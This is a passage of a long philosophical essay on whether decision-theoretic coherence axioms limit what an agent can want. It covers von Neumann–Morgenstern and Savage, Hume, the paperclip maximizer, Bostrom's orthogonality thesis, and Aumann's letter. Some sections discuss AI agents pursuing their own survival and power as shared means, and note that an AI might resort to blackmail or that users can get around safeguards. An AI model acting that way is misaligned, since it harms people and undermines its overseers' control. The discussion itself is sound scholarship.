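# Content neutrality in decision theory: whether coherence requirements limit what an agent can want

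## What coherence requirements are, and what it means to call them neutral

Decision theory is about how an agent's choices ought to follow from its beliefs and desires. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. Most economists and philosophers in the field start from expected utility theory. According to this theory, an agent that is unsure what its options will lead to should prefer the option whose possible results are best on average by the agent's own standards, weighted by how likely they are.

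The theory rests on a few axioms about preferences. An agent whose preferences satisfy them is coherent, and on the usual view a coherent agent can want anything. Somebody who prefers misery to joy can be coherent, so long as her other preferences are consistent with that one. The mathematics settles a good part of this view, though people often write as if it settled all of it. The rest depends on what counts as an outcome, what a utility number measures and how much "rational" is taken to mean, which are not mathematical questions.

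### The four axioms

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect, which older writers call a lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent's preference relation ranks prospects, and A ≽ B means A is at least as preferred as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for the prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

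The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of 1944 on these requirements:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A woman who has lived in Germany all her life and has no attitude at all to the choice between Nebraska and Wyoming, not even indifference, violates it.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A coffee drinker violates it if she prefers one lump of sugar to two and two to three, because she cannot taste the difference and wants less sugar, yet prefers three to one, because that difference she can taste.
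- Independence: if A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p. Someone violates it who prefers tea to coffee but would rather toss a coin for coffee or water than for tea or water.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Someone violates it who prefers ten dollars to nothing and nothing to death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars.

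Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, supplies the Nebraska example, Gustafsson the coffee, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) the ten dollars.

All four axioms have critics. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think it governs the judgments an agent has without requiring a judgment on every question. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without breaking the other axioms. For economists who equate preference with choice, completeness holds automatically, because an agent faced with two options has to do something. Continuity implies that someone who prefers more money to less would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars. Some people swear they never would, but they do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.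 Gustafsson defends the axioms by arguing that an agent who breaks them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free.

### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that these axioms are exactly what it takes for a utility function to exist. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the prospects one can build from them, including prospects whose prizes are further prospects. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if one can assign a number u(O) to every outcome O so that, for all prospects L and M,

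L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M), where EU(L) = Σ L(O) · u(O)

and L(O) is the probability of outcome O in prospect L. Theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. The numbers come out of the preferences, and the agent need never have thought of a number in its life.

Decision theory brings in chance because an agent's attitude to risk supplies information that a ranking of options lacks. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, recounts that at the start of the twentieth century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that a utility of 5 or 500 meant anything. Their doubt has some support if all we have is a ranking. For example, we could give four options the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 5 to record only their order. An even chance of the options numbered 2 and 4 then averages 3, and an even chance of those numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. If we replace the 5 with 10,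 the order stays the same, but the second average rises to 5 and is now the higher of the two.

The encyclopedia entry illustrates the method with holidays. Let A be Cardiff, B Bangkok and C Amsterdam, and suppose a traveller prefers A to B and B to C. Offer her either Bangkok for sure or a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. Say this happens at p = 3/4. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

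u(B) = 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4.

On her preference scale, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she had been indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gave her a very small chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, Bangkok would be barely above Amsterdam.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If Cardiff is 5 and Amsterdam is 1, Bangkok is 4, and the new scale describes her preferences just as well. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility, because subtracting two utilities removes b and dividing two differences cancels a. The step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on both the old scale (1/4 against 3/4) and the new one (1 against 3). The ratios of the utilities themselves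 change, so Cardiff has 4/3 of Bangkok's utility on the old scale and 5/4 on the new one. Calling one outcome twice as good as another on this measure is therefore like calling 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, when the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers may give identical answers to every lottery even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. This already gives neutrality some support, because nobody could work out from the numbers what the outcomes are like, or whether either traveller enjoys anything.

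The theorem still excludes a good deal. The French economist Allais found a pattern in 1953 that many people show and few feel ashamed of. In one version somebody draws a ticket from a hundred. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the others. Many people take the safe option. Now replace the $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 with nothing, in both options. Many people then prefer the gamble. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires

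0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0)

and the second requires the reverse. People explain themselves by pointing out that winning nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain. If so, perhaps "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" is a different outcome from plain "nothing", in which case nobody has broken an axiom. Whether these people are incoherent depends, then, on how finely one describes what they get.

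### Savage: probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, which works for a raffle but not for a mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed cases like hers in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He starts from states, which are ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, and consequences, which are outcomes. An act is a function from states to consequences. For instance, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over all such functions satisfy his six axioms, it behaves as if it had a utility function u, unique up to the choice of scale, and a single probability function P over states, and ranked each act f by the sum of P(s) · u(f(s)) over the states s. Roughly, the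 probabilities are inferred from bets, since someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. That inference is sound only if the prize is worth the same to her however the coin lands, which Savage has to assume.

He must also assume that the agent is not indifferent between all acts. An agent that cares about nothing trivially satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms (every outcome gets the same utility), but it has no preferences between bets from which to infer its beliefs. Theorists usually treat the non-indifference axiom as a technical condition of the proof, and few would conclude from it that apathy is irrational.

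### Two readings of utility

Thoma divides accounts of what utility is into constructivist and realist ones. Constructivists treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, which is how Savage presents it. Realists think utility is something in the agent's psychology that exists whether or not the agent's preferences obey the axioms. Most modern realists take it to be the strength of the agent's desires, so on their view it measures ends the agent already has.

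"Maximize expected utility" is odd advice on the constructivist reading. An agent with coherent preferences already follows it by acting on them, and an agent with incoherent preferences has no utility function to maximize. The advice therefore only requires that an agent's preferences fit the axioms. Calling that requirement neutral means claiming that any single preference can belong to a set of preferences that fits them.

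On the realist reading, the purpose of the advice is to help you choose the means that best serve your ends, given your beliefs. Neutrality is then the claim that the advice holds whatever your ends are. This lets realists criticize some consistent preferences that constructivists must accept. Suppose a man desires health above everything, but his preferences consistently favour whatever makes him ill. He satisfies all four axioms, and a utility function that gives illness a high number represents his preferences, so a constructivist has no objection. A realist objects that his preferences do not serve his desires, though she too does not object to illness as an end.

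Realism does not guarantee neutrality. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, writing about ethics, took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Thoma points out that if a theory of rational choice used their notion, it would seem to follow that nobody can rationally give up her own pleasure for someone else's happiness. That would limit what an agent may want. Realists avoid this limit by letting utility measure desire, whatever the desire is for. Their neutrality therefore depends on a decision about what utility measures, and it is fair to ask them to justify that decision.

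The theorems do not help us choose between the readings. They show that one can describe a coherent agent as an expected utility maximizer. According to Thoma, several philosophers object that other descriptions may fit the same preferences, and that nothing in the proof identifies the one that gives the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

### Two kinds of rationality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) distinguishes substantive rationality, which is responsiveness to reasons, from structural rationality, which is fit among the agent's own attitudes. In one of its examples, a man stakes his life savings on a horse race. He may be perfectly consistent, and if he is irrational, it is because he has strong reasons not to make the bet. In another, a woman intends to buy groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not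 intend to get on her bike. She is structurally irrational, and we can see that without knowing whether she needs groceries.

Judgments of structural rationality typically concern combinations of attitudes, and people who disagree about the individual attitudes can still agree on the judgment. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will want him to give up different beliefs, but they can agree that he cannot sensibly keep both. These judgments also apply to people with vile ends. In an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, believes that this means using a cleaver, and does not intend to use one. Jo is structurally irrational, but it does not follow that she has any reason to pick up the cleaver. The requirement is only that her attitudes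 cohere, and she could meet it by dropping the plan to kill.

Gustafsson calls expected utility theory a structural requirement on preferences, and Darwall treated the principles of decision theory the same way. If they are right, one would expect the axioms to be neutral, because structural requirements are formal, meaning that one can apply them while ignoring what the attitudes are about. The encyclopedia entry makes a weaker claim, that one can abstract from content "at least somewhat".

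Philosophers disagree about how structural and substantive rationality are related. Some reserve the word "rationality" for the structural kind. Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between the two. Others, including Benjamin Kiesewetter, try to reduce the structural kind to the substantive. On their account, a combination of attitudes is incoherent because, in any situation, the agent must lack good reasons for at least one of them. Circular preferences would then be irrational because nobody could have adequate reasons for all of them, and the axioms would rest on claims about what there is reason to want after all.

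The bicycle example is a problem for the reduction. Suppose the woman's reasons allow her to go shopping but do not require it. Then her reasons separately permit her to intend to go, to believe that she needs the bike, and to lack any intention to ride it, but the three together are incoherent. Defenders of the reduction reply that forming the intention to shop changes her reasons. That may be true, but it fits poorly with the lesson of the example of Jo's cleaver, that adopting an end does not by itself create a reason to pursue the means.

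### Hume's finger

The classic statement of neutrality about ends comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and it goes further than decision theory does. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...".

Hume argues that to be contrary to reason is to misrepresent something, as a false belief does. A passion, by which he means any desire or emotion, represents nothing. Being angry is a condition he is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and a condition of that sort cannot be false. He accepts that people may call a passion unreasonable if it rests on belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he adds, the fault strictly lies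 in the judgment. If he longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious and someone convinces him that it is not, the longing stops.

Both of Hume's exceptions concern mistaken beliefs, so neither applies to the coffee drinker, who knows exactly how much sugar is in each cup. Hume even says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what we acknowledge to be our lesser good to our greater good. A decision theorist who cites Hume to support the freedom of ends must therefore justify the axioms on other grounds.

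John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme from moderate Humeans. Both hold that no single preference is irrational, but only moderate Humeans hold that some patterns of preference are irrational, either because they fail to connect means with ends or because they are inconsistent. Moderate Humeans generally look to decision theory for the rules of consistency. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* gives a stronger version of the moderate view, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable, for reasons that concern how finely outcomes are described.

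An anti-Humean, in the sense relevant here, holds that some preferences are irrational taken singly. Preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger would be a good candidate. She need not quarrel with a single axiom. Thoma's remark is that for people who think some ends irrational in themselves, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete theory of practical rationality, and incomplete is a long way from false. So neutrality and Humeanism are separate claims. Neutrality concerns the requirements of coherence, while Humeanism concerns everything that rationality requires, and one can accept the first while rejecting the second. (The label has other uses. In the debate that Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, takes up, some anti-Humeans hold that a rational person desires things just as far as she believes they would be good.)

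### The claim and its tests

For von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a few lines of algebra establish the core of the neutrality claim. Take any two different prospects, P and Q, over a finite set of outcomes, and suppose that someone strictly prefers P. Let the utility of each outcome be its probability in P minus its probability in Q, so that u(O) = P(O) − Q(O). Then

EU(P) − EU(Q) = Σ [P(O) − Q(O)]²,

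which is greater than zero, because P and Q differ somewhere. Ranking all prospects by this utility function satisfies the four axioms, by the representation theorem, and it places P above Q. Every strict preference between different prospects therefore belongs to some coherent set. Nor does it matter what the outcomes are, since the letters in the axioms are variables: exchange "joy" and "misery" throughout a coherent set of preferences and the result is coherent too.

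Content neutrality is the claim that coherence requirements rule out combinations of preferences only because of their pattern, and never rule out a single preference because of what it is about. A whole outlook can still fail these requirements. For example, someone who values gains but would not accept even the slightest chance of telling a lie for any of them violates continuity, even though each of her preferences would be allowed if combined with different ones.

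The proof assumed a fixed list of outcomes, an agent whose preferences are known, and the axioms themselves. Eight cases challenge the claim, several of them by challenging these assumptions.

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only final goal, the only thing it wants for its own sake, is more paperclips. It tests whether the theorems rule out so strange a goal. The economist Robert Aumann's example of a man with a sick wife tests the assumption in Savage's theorem that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Two other cases concern how outcomes are described. Maurice, a traveller, seems to have circular preferences until someone describes his options more finely. A robot that only twitches may count as coherent if its preferences range over world-histories, which are complete courses of events that include its own actions.

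The trader who pays for a series of trades that leaves him with what he started with tests the arguments for the axioms. The hedonist who is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on future Tuesdays raises the question of whether coherence has to hold across time. The wish for a saucer of mud raises the prior question of whether to ascribe such a desire to anyone at all. In the last case, researchers put choices to language models and check the answers for coherence. The difficulty there is measuring how far the answers reveal preferences at all, and how far they depend on how the researchers pose the questions.

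## The paperclip maximizer

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) mentions the paperclip maximizer alongside two other artificial minds, one that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that cares only about calculating decimal places of pi. People usually bring up such examples when they argue about whether a clever machine could have a stupid goal. A short proof settles the easier question of whether the goal is coherent.

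### Any ranking of outcomes will do

Take a finite list of outcomes and give each one a number, u(O), chosen in any way you like. An agent that ranks prospects by the expected value of these numbers satisfies all four axioms:

- Completeness and transitivity hold because the agent compares prospects by comparing numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other, and if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z.
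- Independence holds because EU(pA + (1 − p)C) = p · EU(A) + (1 − p) · EU(C). If EU(A) ≥ EU(B), multiplying both sides by p and then adding (1 − p) · EU(C) to both leaves the order as it was.
- Continuity holds because, if EU(A) ≥ EU(B) ≥ EU(C) and A and C differ in expected utility, the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C when p = [EU(B) − EU(C)] / [EU(A) − EU(C)], which lies between 0 and 1. If A and C have the same expected utility, so does B, and any p will do.

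The independence step also works with > in place of ≥ when p is above zero, so the agent also satisfies strict independence, which says that if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C. The representation theorem depends on this strict half of the axiom, and one of the paperclip goals below violates it.

The proof holds wherever the numbers come from, so they can be the number of paperclips in each outcome. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, relies on the same fact. He grants that treating an agent as an expected utility maximizer is a substantive assumption, but he takes it to be about how the agent chooses means, and so compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

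We can reach the same conclusion without utility functions by extending the earlier exchange of joy and misery. Any one-to-one relabelling gives each outcome the name of exactly one outcome on the list. We can then define a new agent that prefers the relabelled A to the relabelled B whenever the original agent prefers A to B. The new agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when the original agent's do.

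Relabelling the outcomes in an agent's preferences does not affect whether those preferences satisfy the axioms, because the axioms involve only prospects, the preference relation and the mixing of prospects by probabilities. Relabelling the outcomes of every prospect gives the same set of prospects in a different order. Mixing two prospects and then relabelling the result also gives the same prospect as relabelling them first and then mixing. Any violation therefore carries over. If the original agent has circular preferences among A, B and C, the new agent has circular preferences among the relabelled A, B and C, and undoing the relabelling restores the original circle.

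Suppose, for example, that there are three outcomes, and that a philanthropist and a paperclip agent assign them these utilities:

| Outcome | Philanthropist | Paperclip agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People flourish | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Many paperclips | 0 | 10 |

The philanthropist must choose between "neither" for certain and a gamble with a 30 percent chance that people flourish and a 70 percent chance of many paperclips. The gamble is worth 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 0 = 3 to her, which is less than the 4 she assigns to "neither", so she declines it. If "people flourish" and "many paperclips" are swapped, the paperclip agent faces a gamble with a 30 percent chance of many paperclips and a 70 percent chance that people flourish. That gamble is worth 3 to the agent, so it declines too. Each would accept if the chance of its favourite outcome were above 40 percent. The two behave differently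 when they face the same gamble. The paperclip agent would accept the one the philanthropist declined, because it is worth 7 to the agent.

If the paperclip agent violated an axiom, the philanthropist would therefore violate it too. This argument works because none of the four axioms mentions particular outcomes. It would fail for an axiom that required an agent to prefer flourishing to paperclips, because relabelling would turn that axiom into the opposite requirement.

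### Paperclip goals that the axioms exclude

An agent can still want paperclips incoherently. Suppose it gives them lexical priority, so that it always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number of paperclips and considers whether people flourish only to break ties. Let A be one paperclip and general misery, B no paperclips and general flourishing, and C no paperclips and general misery. The agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity then requires some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, but no such p exists. The agent prefers the gamble at any p above zero, because the gamble then has a higher expected number of paperclips than B, and it prefers B at p = 0, where the gamble is just C.

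The agent violates the axiom because it cares slightly about people. If it cared only about paperclips, it would be indifferent between B and C, and p = 0 would satisfy the axiom. It could also become coherent while still caring about people, by valuing each paperclip at one point and flourishing at half a point. Since paperclips come in whole numbers, flourishing would never outweigh a paperclip, and the agent would rank all outcomes as before. It would give up only its preference for even the smallest chance of an extra paperclip over human flourishing, and would now be indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C.

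A very cautious paperclip agent might instead rank prospects by their worst possible result. It strictly prefers ten paperclips for certain to five for certain. But it is indifferent between a fair coin toss for ten or none and a fair coin toss for five or none, because the worst result of each is no paperclips. This violates strict independence, which requires the agent to prefer the toss for ten. It also violates continuity, since no gamble between ten paperclips and none is exactly as good to the agent as five. A coherent agent can be almost as cautious. For example, if its utilities for zero, five and ten paperclips are 0, 0.99 and 1, it will keep five paperclips rather than gamble on ten or none unless its chance of ten is at least 99 percent.

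In both cases the fault lies in how the agent treats chances, and the permutation argument confirms that it does not depend on the agent wanting paperclips. A rescue service that ranked its plans by the smallest number of people each might save would violate strict independence in the same way. Someone who cared about other things but gave human survival lexical priority over them would violate continuity.

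The most difficult case is the agent most people probably imagine, for which every additional paperclip adds the same utility, without limit. The proof above covers this agent as long as each prospect has only finitely many outcomes. Savage's theory also includes acts with infinitely many consequences, and he adds a seventh axiom to the six mentioned earlier to deal with them. Roughly, if one act is at least as good as every consequence that another act might yield, then the first act is at least as good as the second. Together his axioms imply that utility is bounded, meaning that the utilities of all consequences lie between two finite numbers.

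Savage did not expect his axioms to imply that utility is bounded. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993) credits the discovery to Savage and Peter Fishburn, whose proof appeared in a 1970 book. The proof works by contradiction. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent satisfies all seven axioms and its utility is the number of paperclips. A machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the machine makes 2ⁿ paperclips, so the agent has a 1/2 chance of 2 paperclips, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on.

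1. The agent must prefer this gamble to any fixed number of paperclips. Take a million, and imagine a version of the gamble that never pays more than 2 to the power of 1,000,000. Each of the first million tosses adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, and all later tosses together add another 1. The capped gamble is thus worth 1,000,001, which is better than a million, and the uncapped gamble is at least as good as the capped one. A higher cap gives the same result for any larger number.
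2. Now alter the machine so that it makes 4 paperclips instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads. By the same reasoning, the agent must prefer the altered gamble to any fixed number of paperclips.
3. Each gamble is therefore better than every consequence the other might yield. By the seventh axiom each is at least as good as the other, so the agent is indifferent between them.
4. Yet the altered gamble pays more if the first toss lands heads and exactly the same otherwise. By Savage's counterpart of independence, the agent must strictly prefer it.

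The agent cannot be both indifferent between two options and strictly prefer one of them, so no agent with this utility function satisfies all seven axioms. Fishburn's argument applies to every utility function without an upper bound, and a symmetric argument applies to those without a lower bound.

An agent can always want more paperclips and still have bounded utility. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is n / (n + 1,000,000), which always rises with n but never reaches 1. A million paperclips then have a utility of 1/2, so the agent would not trade them for a 50% chance of any number, however large, and a 50% chance of none. An agent that values every paperclip equally would make the trade for a 50% chance of anything over two million. Savage's axioms exclude an unlimited willingness to accept longer odds for bigger prizes, whether the prizes are paperclips or lives saved.

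Whether that counts as a limit on content depends somewhat on what utility is. For a constructivist, who regards utility as a summary of preferences, the bound rules out a pattern of preferences over gambles and leaves neutrality intact. A realist has more reason to doubt neutrality, because somebody might desire each additional paperclip (or each additional life) exactly as strongly as the last, and her preferences could not match those desires without violating Savage's axioms. On this view, she can still want anything, but the axioms limit how strongly she can want ever larger amounts of it.

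One can take the theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms. Wakker thinks the main problem is completeness, Savage's requirement that the agent rank all acts. If utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite expected utility, and Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank them all. He drops completeness, keeps Savage's other requirements, and proves a version of the theorem that allows unbounded utility. On his approach, the paperclip agent can be coherent if it has preferences only between acts whose expected number of paperclips is finite. The agent would also avoid the problem if there were a largest possible number of paperclips, because its utility would then be bounded.

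### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any degree of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He admits a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system might not have the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

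Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for more than skill at choosing means to ends. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that a man indifferent to his own suffering on future Tuesdays would be irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because such a man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully understand without being moved to act on them, an agent might be flawless at choosing means and yet lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. Bostrom focuses on intelligence because he wants to predict what intelligent machines would do, and a machine that isn't fully rational may still be very powerful. One can accept his thesis and still hold that the paperclip maximizer is substantively irrational.

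Bostrom appeals to Hume's theory of motivation, according to which beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Decision theorists usually appeal instead to Hume's claim that no preference is contrary to reason. An opponent might argue that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe certain things about what is good, and that these beliefs would change what it wants. If Hume was right, the beliefs alone could not do this. But Bostrom does not think his thesis depends on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires as we know them.

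Even if a very intelligent agent would have coherent preferences, the proofs above show that becoming more coherent need not push it towards sensible goals or bring it any closer to caring about people. An agent that puts paperclips first and considers people only to break ties can become coherent by ceasing to care about people altogether.

Neutrality cannot establish the orthogonality thesis, though. A utility function is a list of numbers, which is easy to write down in a proof, but a capable paperclip maximizer has to recognize paperclips, predict what will produce more of them and act on the prediction. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal might be hard even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. The orthogonality thesis also doesn't require neutrality, because an agent can be extremely intelligent,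 in Bostrom's sense, without being perfectly rational in every domain.

### Could such an agent exist?

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, which he thinks is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to become much less efficient would be unlikely to have become intelligent. Another goal might be so complicated that describing it would take five planets' worth of material. Both goals have coherent utility functions, so coherence does not guarantee that an agent with a given goal could be built. Armstrong excludes such goals and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other.

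Armstrong begins with agents that could exist only in theory. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. Armstrong reasons that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so there is a version of AIXI that maximizes paperclips. No computer could run AIXI itself, and its computable approximations need enormous resources. To argue that a physically possible agent could have the same goal, he imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal as effectively as possible. If the AIXI-like agent would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the agent that designs it is not.

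Armstrong then asks what someone who denies the thesis is committed to. She must say that for some goal G no efficient algorithm with that goal can exist in the real world. According to Armstrong, it follows that:

- a being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, and with goal G itself, would fail if it tried to design one;
- a human society would fail too, even if it badly wanted to succeed and had a million years and vast resources;
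- a well-resourced human society that was strongly motivated to achieve G could not do so, and neither could any society of aliens;
- no course of reinforcement learning could train a capable agent to pursue G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong finds all of these consequences extraordinarily hard to believe, and I suspect most readers will agree with him about paperclips. However, the consequences are not independent evidence, because they all follow from the denial they are meant to discredit. The consequence about a society achieving G, which Armstrong thinks is especially contrary to what we know of human nature, also shows less than it seems to. A nation that covered its territory in paperclip factories because somebody had threatened to destroy it would be pursuing paperclips as a means of survival. Armstrong can count paperclips among its goals only because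 he uses an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

Armstrong says he has not proved the thesis for agents that humans could build. It would be trivial if programmers gave an agent its utility function as a separate component, because they could replace that function with any other and leave the planning machinery alone. Armstrong distinguishes such a prescriptive utility function from a descriptive one, which merely summarizes an agent's preferences. The representation theorem supplies only the descriptive kind, so it doesn't show that the agent contains a utility function an engineer could replace. Armstrong points out that neural networks and human beings are not built with a replaceable utility function. He therefore makes a weaker claim about agents we could build, that high intelligence puts extremely little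 constraint on their final goals.

### Would one arise?

Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to want some of the same means, such as their own survival. A paperclip maximizer, for example, usually cannot make paperclips if it no longer exists. Tarsney studies which means an agent would want when we know only that it maximizes expected utility. He represents our ignorance of its goals by a probability distribution over utility functions in which reordering the utilities among outcomes does not change an assignment's probability. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is one of the shared means, but also proves that we cannot always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals.

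The axioms permit both the philanthropist's preferences and the paperclip agent's, but that is no evidence of how common either kind of agent will be. Knowing how an agent came to exist would give us a reason to expect some goals more than others.

In 2026, some critics of the orthogonality thesis argued from selection. They claim that agents that survive, improve themselves and compete with others will tend to have goals that favour intelligence, learning and keeping options open. They argue that an agent devoted to paperclips is at a disadvantage because, unlike its rivals, it has to work out again what a paperclip is each time its understanding of physics changes. The critics mostly concede that a paperclip maximizer is possible, but they deny that we should expect one.

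The orthogonality thesis does not imply that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition. And an agent that wants only paperclips has every reason to study physics, acquire resources and improve itself for as long as these lead to more paperclips. If it does this as well as its rivals, selection would do little to favor them over it. How large the burden of translation would be is an empirical question, and the critics have offered analogies with human evolution rather than measurements. A paperclip agent might also get far enough ahead to eliminate its rivals before the burden matters. The critics answer that keeping control would demand constant thought. This is plausible, but it does not follow that the agent would come to value thought for its own sake.

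Heylighen (2026) raises a different objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that knowledge and values cannot be separated in any intelligence that works in the real world. An agent can never examine every possible consequence of its actions. Even in chess, with about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns, there are around 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider. An intelligent agent therefore needs something to direct its attention to what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks values do this. In animals, values evolved together with perception and learning. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it, so the taste is both an evaluation and a prediction.

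Heylighen thinks large language models acquire the two together as well, because they learn from texts by people who mostly share ordinary human values. A model asked to design a system for maximizing paperclip production would draw on what it had learned about machinery and materials, and he puts the probability that it would propose using human flesh at zero. That is surely too strong, since he acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that an AI trying to help a user might resort to blackmail, and that people can get around the safeguards developers train into these systems. In any case, the argument gives us some reason to expect roughly human values from systems that learn from human writing, but much less reason to expect them from an agent trained from the start on the output of a paperclip factory.

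Heylighen also argues that an agent which judged everything by a single utility function would have to evaluate more possibilities than any physical computer could, and so could never become the formidable optimizer of the thought experiment. This is a serious objection to exact maximization, but less serious for Armstrong's thesis, which requires only that an agent achieve its goal effectively with limited resources. Such an agent could use rules of thumb about steel and wire to decide which options to consider. If the objection succeeds, it also applies to every other goal of comparable scope, such as maximizing human happiness, because nobody could calculate the exact course of action that achieves it.

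## Aumann's man with the sick wife, and Savage's constant acts

The proofs about paperclips gave every outcome a single number, whatever else happened in the world. Savage did the same with consequences in his 1954 theory. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to him about a man for whom this fails. The man's wife is about to have an operation that will either kill or cure her, and he values the same prize less if she dies than if she lives. The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), together with Savage's answer.

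Suppose the man gives his wife an even chance of surviving, and a dollar is worth 4 units of utility to him if she lives and 1 if she dies. He can choose either $100 if she survives or $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet on his wife is worth 1/2 · 400 = 200, while the bet on the coin is worth 1/2 · (1/2 · 400 + 1/2 · 100) = 125, so he bets on his wife. Anyone who infers beliefs from bets, as Savage does, will wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive. The inference fails because her death changes how much money matters to him. If her death only made everything worse by a fixed amount, both bets would lose the same amount and their order would not change.

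Savage agreed in his reply that the difficulty was serious, and said he would live with it until something better came along. He was willing to depart far from common sense to keep such cases inside his theory. He told Aumann he could contemplate the wife dying in the medical sense and her husband nevertheless getting her back in good health. His theorem requires him to allow cases like this.

Aumann's man seems consistent. He loves his wife and would value a prize little without her. If Savage's axioms exclude him, it is apparently because of what he cares about, and that would count against content neutrality.

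### The axioms that keep value fixed

Savage's axioms P3 and P4 keep the value of a consequence the same from state to state. Both refer to what an agent would rather have whichever state occurs.

According to P3, if you prefer wine to water outright, you must also prefer wine to water in the event of rain, so long as your choice makes no difference to what you get if it stays dry. The converse holds too. The axiom does not apply to null events, in which you don't care what you get. Savage assumes you assign those events a probability of zero.

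Under P4, if you would rather bet on rain than on snow for a $100 prize, you must also prefer to bet on rain for a $9 prize, or for any other prize worth winning. Without this axiom, which event you think more likely could depend on the prize.

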